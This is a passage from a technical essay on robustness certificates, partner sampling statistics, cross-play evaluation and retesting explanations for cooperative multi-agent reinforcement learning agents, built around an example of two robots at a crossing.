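Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With p = 0.99, σ = 0.1 and B = 0.1, the guarantee is 0.91, so the bound on the collision probability rises from 1% to 9%.

The same calculation works for a team if we treat all its observations as one long list, but the changes then add up across robots as well as time. If an adversary can shift one reading on each of two robots by 0.03 at each of 20 ticks, B is 0.03 × √40, or about 0.19, and the guarantee falls to 0.67. The certificate applies only to the noisy policies, which may perform worse than the originals.

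*Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) develops smoothing for teams and computes lower bounds on their total reward. Teams trained with VDN earned more reward than those trained with QMIX but tolerated only smaller changes, so a high score again did not indicate robustness. For single agents, *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) found that training them to avoid risk generally gave better guarantees, especially against large changes, although more caution didn't always help.

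None of this covers a new partner, because the certificate assumes that only the observations change. At the crossing, the north robot's camera shows the same image of an east robot at the entrance, whichever company built that robot. Changing the partner therefore changes the observation by zero, which is within any bound, even though the new partner Goes when the old one Waits.

A bound on changes in actions is more relevant. Suppose that, after every possible history, the new east robot's probability of choosing Go differs from the old one's by at most δ. By the same argument that links a decision tree to its network, the collision probability over T ticks rises by at most Tδ. With T = 20 and δ = 0.0005, the rise is at most one percentage point, so the bound could be useful for a partner that has had a very small update. For a robot with the opposite convention, δ is 1, and the bound is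 too large to limit the collision probability.

### How many partners are enough?

Engineers who can't prove anything about new partners can test a sample of them. Suppose a share q of the partners in some population would cause a failure. An engineer draws n partners independently and gives each one a test that would expose the failure. All of them pass with probability (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>. With q = 0.01 and n = 299, this is 0.0495. So if 299 partners produce no failure, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate in that population is below 1%. Smaller samples give much weaker limits:

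| Partners tested, all without failure | 95% upper limit on the share that would fail |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 11 | 24% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Running 10,000 episodes with one partner measures the risk for that pair precisely, but it still samples only one partner, so the limit on risk across the population of partners stays at 95%. Hu and colleagues played 10,000 games for each pair of Hanabi agents, but each agent met only 11 new partners.

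The engineer also has to test each partner for long enough. If a bad partner is one that causes a collision in at least 1% of encounters, the engineer needs 299 encounters with a bad partner to have a 95% chance of seeing a collision. Testing 299 partners this way takes 89,401 encounters. Because the test can miss a few bad partners, the limit on the share of bad partners rises slightly, to about 1.05%.

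Reusing agents can easily overstate the sample size. Researchers usually pair every agent with every other, so eight training runs give 28 pairs. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* that these pairs aren't independent, which invalidates the usual confidence intervals. They use each run only once in each comparison. In one of their experiments, three of eight runs produced noticeably weaker agents. If every agent played every other, at least one of those three would be in 18 of the 28 pairs.

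Wolski and colleagues also found that cross-play scores tend to cluster at several levels, so the average may not match any actual pair's score, just as −5 is the score for neither a collision nor two robots that wait. The researchers trained only eight agents per version because one run took up to nine hours on a graphics processor. At that rate, training 299 partners would take up to 112 days on one processor.

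The result also holds only for the population that supplied the partners. The self-play agent that Hu and colleagues chose to test with people had scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in random seed, but it averaged 9.15 with 20 human players. Their Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 with the same people, but 45% of its games still ended because the players made too many mistakes.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) argues that cross-play between agents trained with the same method isn't a rigorous test, and adds 40 partners from four other training methods. Wolski and colleagues tried a smaller change, pairing agents from 11 different implementations of Other-Play. The average score was 4.85, close to the 4.89 for agents from the same implementation. This is reassuring for Other-Play in the one game they tested, but they didn't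 test partners that follow a different learning rule.

Testing a policy against random opponents is weak evidence that it will withstand an attacker, because an attacker doesn't choose a strategy at random. If 0.5% of possible opponents can defeat the policy, a random sample of 299 will include none of them about 22% of the time. An attacker who searches for a winning strategy may still find one.

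### Retesting an explanation

If only the east robot changes, some explanations of the north robot remain true. The north robot's network still turns the same history into the same action probabilities, so a proof that it Waits whenever its camera shows another robot still holds. Claims that depend on the east robot's behaviour, such as those about the team's usual plan, each robot's share of an outcome and the meaning of a message, need new evidence.

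Even a description of the north network alone may become less accurate, because a new partner leads the network into different situations. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes this as a shift in the distribution of trajectories. Suppose a decision tree matched the north network in 99% of the old situations. With the new partner, 10% of situations are of a new kind, and the tree matches the network in only 70% of those. Overall fidelity is still 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 96.1%, even though the tree is wrong in 30% of the new situations.

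An engineer could retest an explanation like this:

1. Feed the old east robot's recorded histories to the new robot's network, and list the situations in which it would act differently.
2. Write down what the explanation predicts for the new pair, such as which robot goes first.
3. Run the new pair in a simulator and compare its behaviour with the predictions. Score situations that are missing from the old records separately.
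4. Repeat the interventions behind any causal claim, for example by replacing a message and continuing the run.
5. Correct the explanation where it failed, and verify the safety property again for the new pair.

The first step takes little work and would reveal the opposite convention at the crossing before the two robots met. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) found that cross-play scores rise almost linearly with a measure of similarity between the agents' policies, which supports using such comparisons as a warning. But high similarity can't replace the other steps, because two east robots may agree in every recorded situation except at the entrance to the crossing, where the difference matters most.

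If engineers retrain the north robot itself, they have to redo every explanation of its network. Retraining can change which activations carry a piece of information, so a probe trained on the old network may detect something else in the new one, or nothing.

Explanations might hold for more partners when the agent adapts to its partners. Zhang and colleagues trained their cooking agent to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what its partner does. The trained agent predicted the movements of many AI partners well above chance, and its activations also carried information about a partner's skill. An explanation such as "the agent leaves the pot alone because it predicts that its partner will use the pot" could hold for many partners, since the prediction changes with the partner. When Zhang and colleagues left out this prediction task during training, cross-play scores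 fell, which shows that the task helps an agent learn. To show that the trained agent acts on a particular prediction, an experimenter would still have to edit its activations and rerun the game, as with the crossing robots, but with partners the agent has never met.
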